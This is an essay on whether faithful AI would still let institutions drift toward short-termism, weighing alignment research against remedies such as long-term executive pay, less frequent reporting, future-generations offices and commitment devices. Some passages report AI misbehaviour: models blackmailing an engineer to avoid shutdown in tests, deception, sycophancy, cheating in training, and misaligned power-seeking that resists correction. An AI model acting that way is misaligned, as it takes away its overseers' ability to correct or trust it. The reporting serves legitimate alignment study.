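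Advice may also help people with a weak will, but only if the adviser is firm. Someone who sets a limit on social media on Sunday already knows why it is a good idea. On Monday evening they need a reminder, or an adviser that won't help them get round the limit. GoalPref-Bench suggests that an adviser could be useful the first time they ask but not by the tenth. They could tell it on Sunday to ignore their pleas on Monday, but an adviser that serves present wishes might obey the latest instruction instead.

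Advice helps least when principals already know the harm they are doing and gain from ignoring it. An adviser could tell finance executives more precisely how much value they lose by smoothing earnings, but the executives would still fear how investors would react to a missed target. The official who hides the long hospital cases also knows the harm. A very capable adviser might even make matters worse by working out exactly how long the official can wait before anyone notices.

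In these cases, advising the people who set the rewards may be more useful. If investors' advisers could distinguish a company that was investing wisely from one that was failing, executives would have less to fear from a disappointing quarter. Davidson thought many problems of political oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI system to represent their political interests. Such a system might notice that the long cases were missing from the hospital's reports and tell voters before the election, so that the official lost votes for hiding them.

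This works only if investors and voters want what the executive or official is neglecting. If today's voters gain from leaving a debt or a polluted river to people not yet born, excellent advisers will help them find the candidate most willing to do it.

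## What technical alignment work would and would not fix

Most technical alignment research tries to change the AI system, or what people can find out about it, rather than the principal's decisions. Better ways of checking AI work would ease the verification limit. Training a model's aims, or looking inside it for hidden ones, addresses AI motivation. Neither changes what a principal prefers, though a developer could work around those preferences by building systems that serve principals' reflective interests.

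Anna prefers quick fixes, Bruno can't tell which vendor's system makes lasting repairs, and Carla's system makes quick fixes against her wishes. Suppose one kind of research succeeded completely and every vendor used the results.

| What research achieves | Anna | Bruno | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can check AI work in time | Quick fixes continue | He keeps the vendor that makes repairs | Little changes, because she can already check |
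| AI systems try to do what their principals want now | Quick fixes continue | Repairs begin, and no rival offers him anything else | Repairs begin |
| AI systems serve reflective interests | Repairs begin if she would want them on reflection | Repairs begin | Repairs begin |

Real research is far from complete success, and it is advancing faster on some of these problems than on others.

### Checking work that people can't judge

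Bruno has to supervise a system that knows more about maintenance than he does. Researchers can study his problem by putting a weak AI model in his place. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an experiment in which the company asked Claude to find effective ways for weak models to act as "teachers" while a stronger model trained. Researchers who know the right answers can measure how much a poor supervisor achieves. But a weak model's mistakes may differ from Bruno's, and a vendor has more reason to exploit his.

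In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI do the alignment research. Their automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model and kept working to improve the benchmark scores. They took on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced these failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, did worse.

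Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks can measure success. They contrasted this work with research on supervising tasks that people struggle to judge, where people could miss an automated researcher's errors because of the same flawed judgment the research is supposed to help. AI is therefore speeding up the part of alignment research that benchmarks can measure, but Bruno needs progress on a part that mostly lacks them, so alignment research may also drift in the way Christiano describes.

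### Training and inspecting a model's aims

In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would improve a model's behaviour generally, not just in those tests.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system turning down temptations very similar to those in three tests of misbehaviour. Its average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI system reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 per cent.

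In another kind of example, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

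Training on cases that resemble the tests can also hide a problem. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations that model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model Anthropic released with the newer methods. A test score is itself a proxy, and a developer who trains on it may no longer be able to tell what is wrong.

Kutasov and colleagues did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating. A thumbs-up for every flattering answer would work against lessons in ethics. Explaining to Carla's system why repairs matter would likewise not be enough, and her engineers would also need to replace the weekly scores that trained it to make quick fixes.

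*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December by the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. It reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods carry over to new situations much better than others, because even the best methods could still fail in many of the situations a model meets in real use.

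Inspecting a model's internal activity might reveal problems that training misses. Anthropic has developed a tool, called an NLA, that describes this activity in ordinary language. AI investigators equipped with it were better at working out why a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned was misbehaving, even without seeing the data that had made it misaligned. But the researchers already knew there was a fault to find. After Claude models were involved in real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. It also couldn't trace Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause.

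Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey noted that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes tools for looking inside models more urgent.

All this work needs a target, and the developer chooses it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a specification for their behaviour, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. Anthropic uses its own document in a similar way, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

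A developer could therefore write a specification that requires a model to do what users would want on reflection. If Anna would want her repairs after thinking it over, she might get them that way. But she could also cancel the contract and buy from a vendor whose specification prioritizes her present wishes.

### Where another researcher would do most good

Critch posted the story of the production web on 31 March 2021, and much of the discussion beneath it concerned research priorities. Shulman thought that reasonably effective ways to make AI systems help their principals, without lying to them or killing them, would "eliminate a supermajority of the risk". He thought competition was dangerous mainly because it leads people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom. Christiano thought that preserving human values would require very little sacrifice unless alignment turned out to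 be hard, so he saw research on aligning one system with one principal as the easiest way to make progress.

Vanessa Kosoy argued that such systems could then work out how to cooperate. Even systems that were bad at cooperating could design successors that were better at it, and each would have a reason to do so if it thought the others might do the same. Another reader asked why automated chief executives wouldn't each present their boards with a plan for slowing down and then negotiate with the other companies.

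Critch replied that companies were already trying hard to make AI do what they wanted, and that he would reconsider if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying. He therefore thought one more researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries that use AI could bargain with and govern one another. He suggested multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn while interacting, and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences. He wasn't asking existing alignment researchers to change fields.

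Shulman was sceptical of the technical part of this plan, because aligned systems could do the work once they were clever enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. Christiano also preferred research on how existing people and institutions cooperate.

One commenter described a case that might support Critch. Two AI systems are each mostly aligned, giving 90 per cent of their weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources, but they learn to compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable. But the commenter added that systems this bad at bargaining would also be bad at acquiring resources, and might cripple each other before they ruined the planet.

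Critch expected the parts of rival countries that focus on production to cooperate with one another better than the countries did. Christiano asked for an example, arguing that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese firms for free would lose ground to one that sold them, and that selling them would also be better for the United States. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But two firms that faithfully served their owners could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why production would escape its owners' control.

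Critch's proposal better fits the milder case, in which two boards drop their check-ins to keep up with each other and both end up worse off. Their chief executives may already be faithful, so better alignment wouldn't help, but an agreement would. The chief executives might be able to negotiate one, as Kosoy's argument suggests, but Critch pointed to competition law as an obstacle. That law would have to change if it forbids the agreement.

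Kulveit and colleagues argue that alignment is not enough because institutions could stop needing people. On that view, better bargaining between firms wouldn't be enough either. Two firms that no longer need workers or customers could have AI that serves them faithfully and an excellent agreement with each other, and still neglect everyone else.

Davidson gave two reasons in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving this problem until later. First, people will understand a gradual loss of influence better once it begins and can respond then, whereas it may be too late to respond once an AI takeover or a coup is apparent. Second, he doubted that AI would stay only partly aligned for long, though he accepted that it might. Developers could set millions of systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems were aligned well enough to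 make progress, their successors would be better aligned and would make more progress. If not, the danger would be closer to the familiar one of misaligned AI taking power.

A reader of Christiano's 2019 post had already pointed out a weakness in this hope: AI systems that are only somewhat aligned may solve the wrong problem, so the plan is most likely to work if people can check the solutions. But if people can check them, the reader argued, supervising AI was not so hard in the first place. The results of Chen and colleagues make Davidson's feedback loop more believable for failures that benchmarks can measure, but they don't answer the reader's objection for other failures.

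Few people in these debates gave numbers, and those numbers are personal judgements made at particular times. In 2019, Christiano's median forecast was that people would avoid catastrophe. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Critch gave a probability of at least 10 per cent for extinction through a gradual loss of control and at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by one system. He said both had fallen considerably in about three years, because computer scientists were discussing the risks more openly and governments were putting pressure on the industry. In 2025, Davidson guessed that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

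Critch's 10 per cent estimate isn't conditional on researchers solving alignment, so it doesn't measure the danger that would remain if they did. Shulman observed that it might include a rebellion by several companies' software. Davidson's guess is conditional on solving alignment, but it is only a ratio. If the dangers he compared it with had a combined chance of 20 per cent, it would imply 2 per cent. It also excludes every case in which most people lose their influence and a few keep theirs, so it is of little use for estimating how much drift faithful AI would allow.

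### Power-seeking and permanence

Christiano later clarified how Part I of his story could become a lasting catastrophe. In another forum discussion, a commenter argued that such a catastrophe would require AI systems that seek power, meaning that they gain resources and avoid correction because both are useful for almost any goal. The commenter accepted that society might come to depend on AI that pursues proxies, but saw no permanent problem as long as people could find and correct its faults. YouTube's recommendation algorithm, for example, started out maximising clicks, and the company later modified it to learn from human feedback. Improving social media had proved easier than banning it, which might be very hard.

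Christiano agreed that the catastrophic versions involve misaligned power-seeking, which he called "the main way the problem is locked in". Proxies might also make AI less useful for problems without quick feedback, such as improving governance. He saw this as a missed chance to do better, like the failures of the education system, and not as a threat to humanity's existence in itself.

If he is right, alignment could leave much of the drift in place but keep it correctable. Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance each year of a reform that ends the drift. If that chance stays constant, reform has about a 92 per cent chance of coming within 50 years and is almost certain eventually. If AI systems resist reform and the yearly chance halves every ten years, there is about a 36 per cent chance that reform never comes.

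Dependency and regulatory capture, two of the mechanisms Clarke described, could lower the yearly chance in the same way even if every AI system were faithful. Christiano called power-seeking the main mechanism, so his view allows for these two but implies that they are weaker than power-seeking.

The correction in the YouTube example also depended on the company wanting it. The company could change its algorithm and chose to. If it had cared only about clicks, it would have left the algorithm as it was, even though changing it would have been just as easy. Likewise, the AI system used by the official who hides the long hospital cases would start reporting them if the official told it to.

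### When alignment helps careless or malicious principals

Success in alignment could also make the drift worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned system of this kind might take power from humanity, but an aligned one would pursue its principals' goals even if these were "thoughtless or even malicious". Deliberate misuse on this scale requires a fair degree of alignment, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with a system that doesn't reliably follow orders.

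Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard this as a trade-off that depends on circumstances, not an inescapable dilemma. They argue that alignment methods that don't increase misuse are possible in principle, but they think that many current methods, and the improvements they foresee, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The same trade-off might exist for today's AI, with less severe risks on both sides.

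The argument is mainly about catastrophe, but it also applies to ordinary short-termism. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if the AI system departs from its orders at any step. A system that follows each order 90 per cent of the time completes the plan about 35 per cent of the time, while one that follows each order 99 per cent of the time completes it about 90 per cent of the time. Greater reliability helps both a mayor who wants to repair the levees and the official who wants to hide the long cases. Whether it adds to the drift towards short-termism depends on which of them uses it more.

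Better alignment may also lead companies to use AI carelessly sooner. Critch argued that, by default, companies deploy a technology once it is reliable enough to benefit them, even if it is not reliable enough to keep a world full of such systems safe. Christiano thought this was inconsistent with the production web scenario, where companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable. Both could happen, since a company desperate to keep up may accept less reliability than one with a comfortable lead.

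The training that Kutasov and colleagues developed seems to avoid part of the trade-off. In its most effective examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model gives thoughtful advice in line with its constitution. A model that learns from these examples should behave better itself and be less willing to help with misconduct, because Anthropic aligned it with the constitution and not simply with whoever is giving the orders. Work by Li and colleagues suggests that another developer could use similar methods to give a model quite different values, so the protection depends on the quality of the document and on the people who write it.

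To reduce the risk of misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, AI control and especially good governance. Robustness makes it harder for people to trick a model into breaking its rules, and AI control limits the damage a model can do even if its aims are wrong. Neither would stop the official, who is an authorised user and can have the model leave the long cases out of a report without tricking it.

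## Remedies aimed at the principal

When an official has an AI system leave the long hospital cases out of a report, the remedy is to change what the official gains by hiding them, or to give part of the decision to someone else, rather than to align the system better. Shareholders, parliaments and ordinary people have long used pay, laws and self-imposed limits to do this, so there is some evidence about how well these remedies work. Faithful AI strengthens some of them, because a principal whose incentives change can change the system's behaviour at once, without staff clinging to the old targets. It weakens others by helping principals comply on paper while carrying on as before.

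### Paying executives for later results

A company can pay its executives partly in shares they can't sell for several years. If such an award raised the weight Anna gives to next year from 0.4 to above 0.5, she would order lasting repairs, and a faithful AI system would make them.

Comparing companies that pay this way with companies that don't would prove little, since a company that is doing well can more easily be patient. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, avoided this problem by studying close votes. They collected 808 shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay that large companies put to a vote between 1997 and 2012. Most failed by a wide margin, but 65 finished within five percentage points of the threshold. At Lucent Technologies, for example, a proposal passed in 2005 with 50.1 per cent. Whether a proposal gets 50.1 or 49.9 per cent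 is largely chance, so companies just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be alike.

On the day of the vote, narrow approval raised a company's share price by 1.14 per cent compared with narrow rejection. For the median company in the sample, worth $14.2 billion, that is about $160 million. Profits dipped slightly in the following year and rose later. The companies spent more on research and obtained more patents, including more that led nowhere and more that proved very influential. One would expect these results if managers had been turning down good but slow projects. They count against the view that boards already strike the right balance when they penalise managers for a bad quarter, at least in these companies.

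The votes were not binding, so the estimate measures the effect of approving the new pay, not of adopting it. Long-term pay rose afterwards, but some boards probably ignored the vote. If only half the boards acted on it, the effect of full adoption would be about twice the estimate. However, Flammer and Bansal warned against applying their results to companies without activist shareholders. Where nearly half the shareholders wanted a change, they may have had good reason to think their managers short-sighted, so imposing the same pay on every company could do less good.

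Executives who are paid in shares may also be patient only until the day they can sell them. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) linked the approach of that day to cuts in investment. An AI system that faithfully maximised the value of an executive's shares could plan for the date years in advance and hide the cuts better than the executive could. Boards could make this harder by spreading out the dates when shares can be sold and setting some after the executive has left. But share awards don't make executives care about harm that the company will never pay for, such as the poisoned groundwater in Roe's argument.

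### Reporting less often

If a new factory takes two years to earn anything, a company that reports quarterly has to publish eight disappointing sets of figures first, while one that reports half-yearly publishes four. Reporting less often might therefore give managers more time before investors lose faith.

The best evidence for this comes from the opposite change, when US companies were made to report more often. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970, and some stock exchanges imposed stricter rules earlier. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) compared firms that had to start reporting more often with firms whose schedule stayed the same. Investment in fixed assets fell by 1.5 to 1.9 per cent of total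 assets and stayed lower for at least five years. These firms normally invested about 9 per cent a year, so the cut was close to a fifth.

When the firms reported more often, their productivity and sales growth fell, and the cut in investment came mainly from industries where investment takes a long time to pay off. If the reports had simply stopped managers from wasting money, the firms should have produced as much as before with less equipment. Both findings therefore point to short-termism, though in an economy of more than fifty years ago.

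Britain's experience looks like a contradiction. Its regulators began to require quarterly reports in 2007 and stopped in 2014. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found no material effect on investment, though quarterly reporting was associated with more analyst coverage and more accurate forecasts. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021) reached the same conclusion about investment and added that companies that went back to half-yearly reports lost some of their analysts.

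The two countries, however, changed different reporting requirements. Kraft and colleagues point out that the British rule required only a written statement about the business, and that 94 per cent of the companies that began issuing one because of the rule included no quarterly sales or earnings. Dropping such a statement relieves little pressure, so the British result is weak evidence about what would happen if American companies stopped publishing full quarterly accounts. The American result is not much better evidence, because managers who have spent their careers meeting quarterly targets may not change when the reports stop.

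*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a laboratory experiment, suggests that frequent reporting makes people modestly more short-termist. It also found that frequent reports did not reduce excessive investment. Letting managers announce non-binding investment plans did reduce it, but only when reports were infrequent. Half-yearly accounts might therefore work better if companies also said what they were building and why.

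The United States may soon provide a larger test. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let listed companies replace their quarterly reports with a half-yearly one. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, found that 99.5 per cent of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the plan by 8 August, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, replied that many critics had misunderstood a rule that gives companies a choice, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). Opponents object to that very choice because managers would make it without a shareholder vote, according to the campaign page Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). The SEC had not adopted the rule by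 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported a group of professors' view that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

In a letter on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, CFA Institute reported that 85 per cent of respondents to its survey thought managers' incentives and pay mattered significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting. The survey records only opinions, but it is more useful than letters from people who chose to write, which are a poor guide to whether the rule would work.

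Making the rule optional creates a further difficulty. Kraft and colleagues cite theoretical work in which managers would like to disclose less so that they can invest for the long term, but end up disclosing more because they can't credibly promise to keep quiet. If most companies kept reporting every quarter, investors would wonder what the others were hiding. But investors would read little into silence if most companies switched to reporting less often, as opponents expect, and the pressure might then ease.

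Investors' AI systems could defeat the remedy without breaking any rule. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that tools which analyse market data in real time will make boards more short-sighted. A fund whose AI system estimates a shop's sales every evening from card payments doesn't have to wait for the shop's accounts. To make boards less short-sighted, the tools would have to assess long-term investments as accurately as they estimate daily sales.

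### Offices for future generations

Officials can't be given shares that tie their pay to their country's future, so some parliaments have created offices to represent people who can't yet vote. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to set objectives for a healthier, more equal and more resilient country, and to take account of long-term needs and prevention when pursuing them. A commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation must explain why, but the commissioner can't block its decision.

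Supporters' best-known example is a planned motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The commissioner opposed it, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. But the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, considered the cost alone a sufficient reason to drop it, so the Act may not have changed the outcome. In the same year, campaigners tried to use the Act in court to stop a school closure. The judge turned them down, describing the Act's central duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

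The Auditor General for Wales has to check how public bodies apply the Act. The first full report, in 2020, found that they were applying it, but not consistently, and that short-term funding made it hard to plan ahead. The second, *No time to lose* (2025), gave examples of improvement but concluded that the Act was not driving the system-wide change intended. After ten years, the Act had helped officials who wanted to look further ahead but had done much less to persuade the others.

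In 2001 Israel's parliament created a stronger office, the Commission for Future Generations, led by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from the government and ask for time to comment on bills. Being able to seek a delay near the end of a session gave him more influence than advice alone would have. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the commission. Members complained about its cost and its interference in their work. Two cases can't establish a rule, but an office powerful enough to interfere with short-sighted politicians gives them a reason to abolish it.

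Constitutional protection would make that harder. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes prevention budgets that a government could change only with a supermajority, to stop it from draining them in a crisis. Sahoo accepts that this is wasteful, since the money would stay with the flood planners even when hospitals needed it more. In his simulations, milder measures, such as registers that let people contest AI decisions, only delay the point of no return by 10 to 15 years, but his equation rules out recovery from the start.

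Faithful AI would make a duty like the Welsh one easier to evade. A council that had already decided to close a library could have its AI system write an excellent assessment of the long-term effects within a minute, with every required heading. A commissioner could also use AI to read every plan in the country and compare its promises with what each council did five years later. Which of them gains more depends on whether the commissioner can get the records and whether anything happens to a council that breaks its promises.

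### Limits that people set for themselves

People use a commitment device to make it harder or more expensive for themselves to do something they expect to regret. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment on phone use, for example, people who could set limits on their use spent about 16 per cent less time on the most tempting apps over twelve weeks.

Such devices work outside social media as well. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) studied a bank in the Philippines that offered customers an account that locked their money until a date or savings target they chose. It paid no extra interest, yet 28 per cent of those offered the account opened one. A year later, average savings among everyone offered it, including those who declined, had grown by about 80 percentage points more than in a control group. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher version on smokers, who deposited their own money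 and lost it if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11 per cent signed up, and the offer raised the share of people who passed a surprise test after a year by about 3 percentage points. Low take-up is a limitation because these devices reach only people who know they have a problem and want to be stopped.

An AI assistant could be a much more flexible commitment device than a locked account. It could ask a user in January what they wanted from the year, and in March decline to place an order that would spend the money they were saving for a course. But a system that followed the user's present wishes would place the order as soon as the user insisted. It might even help the user get around older commitment devices, for instance by finding another way into an app they had blocked. Kelley and Riedl's simulated adviser became more likely to abandon a long-term goal with each round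 of argument, so asking a language model to be firm is an unreliable solution.

A user could make a limit harder to abandon on impulse by adding a delay. The assistant would have no power to lift the limit at once, and ordinary software would lift it 24 hours after the user asks. The user would keep the final say but could not talk the software into lifting the limit in a moment of temptation. A useful trial would give some people an assistant that obeys the latest instruction and others an assistant with this delay, then compare what they did and what they regretted several months later. Satisfaction on the day would be the wrong measure, because an effective limit annoys people when they are most tempted to break it.

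### Directors and signatures

When a company lets AI agents make decisions, the law still holds its directors responsible for acting in the company's best interests. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* argues that boards must make sure the agents stay "on task" and don't harm the company or the public. In principle, this gives directors a reason to care what their agents are working toward.

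Shareholders hardly ever win lawsuits over this duty. Courts are reluctant to second-guess business decisions, and in some countries, such as Ireland, they ask mainly whether the directors honestly believed they were helping the company. A challenge has a better chance if a director never considered the company's interests, acted in bad faith or withheld important information. For example, the head of a board's technology committee might know from an audit that an AI system had failed in a trial, and say nothing while the board approved its use across the company. Shareholders might therefore be able to enforce the duty against an executive who hides a bad forecast, but not against a board that reads the forecast and goes ahead.

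It is also unclear whose future the duty protects. Lawyers disagree about whether a company's interests are those of its current shareholders, who may want a higher share price this year, or those of the company as a lasting body. Under the first reading, a board could order quick fixes without breaching the duty. Even under the second, it could leave outsiders to bear the harm its decisions cause.

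A faithful AI could make the duty easier to enforce by recording every warning it gave the board, unless directors told it not to. Courts or legislators could prevent that by requiring companies to keep the records, which would also make it riskier for executives to avoid asking.

A more direct rule would require a person to sign off before an AI agent does anything hard to reverse, such as closing a plant or dismissing the last mechanics who understand the machines. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month. Managers who spent three minutes on each would need 500 hours and would learn little about any of them. If only 20 decisions are hard to reverse, managers could spend three hours on each, or 60 hours in total.

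The evidence on human approval is discouraging. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. They tend to defer to the software or overrule it in the wrong places, and their presence makes a bad system look safe. Most of these policies, though, cover large numbers of routine cases, and people who make only a few slow decisions a month should have more time to think about each one.

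Sahoo supports compulsory human decisions for a different reason. He expects people to lose the ability to govern if they stop practising, and doesn't claim that they decide better than AI. This is a better argument for sign-off than the hope that a tired manager will catch a superior system's mistakes. But practice helps only if the person does some of the thinking before seeing the AI's recommendation.

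Requiring a signature does not help if the person signing is the short-sighted one, since Anna would approve her own quick fixes. The rule should also require the signature of someone who will live with the later consequences, such as the owner of the machines or the manager of the plant that will inherit them. It should also count small steps together. A company can reverse one dismissal but not forty, and a faithful agent could spread the forty over a year if its principal wanted to avoid a review.

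### Agreements between rivals

A binding agreement between rivals can remove the gain from moving first. The two boards with automated chief executives could sign one that requires both to keep their check-ins. Each company was worth 10 if both boards kept them and 7 if neither did. If only one board dropped them, its company was worth 12 and the other was worth 4.

Suppose the boards sign a contract with a penalty of 2.5 for dropping the check-ins. Neither board wants to drop them first, because it would get 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 instead of 10. But if one board drops them, the other gets 4.5 by dropping them too and only 4 by keeping them, so the agreement collapses. With a penalty above 3, keeping the check-ins is better for each board whatever the other does. If the boards have only an even chance of catching a violation, the penalty has to be above 6.

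The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts its members' trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country gains little by refusing to join. Governments have since phased out about 99 per cent of these chemicals. They were lucky that only a few companies made the chemicals and that those companies soon had substitutes to sell.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how rivals get round an agreement that covers only what they can count. Five powers limited their battleships, which slowed the race to build them for more than a decade. The navies then built heavy cruisers up to the size the treaty allowed, and Japan eventually withdrew. Two boards that promised to meet their chief executives every week could likewise keep the promise but cut each meeting to five minutes.

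Faithful AI would help negotiators find terms that suit everyone, but it would also help each party find loopholes in them. Its worst effect may be to make secrets easier to keep. Western governments learned how large the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme was partly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. A programme staffed by faithful AI would have no defectors, so parties to an agreement about AI would need to inspect things that are hard to hide, such as large data centres, and could rely less on informants.

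### Who would adopt the rules

All these remedies face the objection that short-sighted principals would have to adopt them. A board that cared enough about the future to pay its executives for long-term results might have little need to do so. Sahoo makes a version of this objection when he argues that institutions absorbed by crises will not pay for the safeguards they need.

Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on the kind of impatience. Suppose Anna decides today how the crew will spend its time next year. An hour of quick fixes will then prevent 3 hours of stoppages next year. An hour of repairs will prevent 1 hour next year and 4 the year after. If the present simply has a special pull on her, she gives both future years the same weight of 0.4:

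repairs: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.0, quick fixes: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

She would happily commit next year's crew to repairs, although she still wants quick fixes now. But if she gives each year 0.4 of the weight of the year before, the later year counts for only 0.16:

repairs: 0.4 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 1.04, quick fixes: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

In that case she would refuse, however early anyone asked her.

Many people seem willing to commit to a long-term plan if the sacrifice comes later. Thaler and Benartzi (2004) offered employees a plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which they agreed to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. At the first company to try it, 78 per cent of those offered the plan joined, and their saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay over 40 months. They could leave at any time, but most stayed. Politicians could take the same approach by passing rules that take effect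 after the next election.

Impatient principals may also accept a rule if somebody rewards them for it immediately. In May 1997 Britain's new government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, and so gave up the power to cut them before an election. The government's long-term borrowing costs fell at once, because lenders expected less inflation. Similarly, the narrow votes that Flammer and Bansal studied raised the share price, so even a shareholder who planned to sell the next morning gained.

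In other cases, someone else binds the principal. Shareholders change executives' pay, and voters can restrain politicians. Swiss voters did so in 2001, when about 85 per cent backed a constitutional limit on federal deficits. But a binding rule relies on a measure, which can itself lead people away from the rule's purpose. Germany adopted a similar limit in 2009, which counted borrowing but not the state of roads and bridges. Critics blamed it for years of neglected repairs, and in March 2025 parliament loosened it by the required two-thirds majority to pay for defence and infrastructure.

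The reply fails when a principal is impatient in the second Anna's way, gains nothing today from being bound, and answers to nobody who is harmed by its choices. A government that leaves a polluted river to people born fifty years from now may meet all three conditions, since today's voters share in the savings and the victims can't vote. Powerful states also have no higher authority to enforce promises between them. Faithful AI could put more principals in this position. Shareholders and voters can bind executives and governments only while they have some power over them, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, that power will weaken as institutions stop needing people's work and taxes. Rules that need the consent of the powerful are therefore easier to pass while governments still have to win elections and companies still have to answer to their owners.
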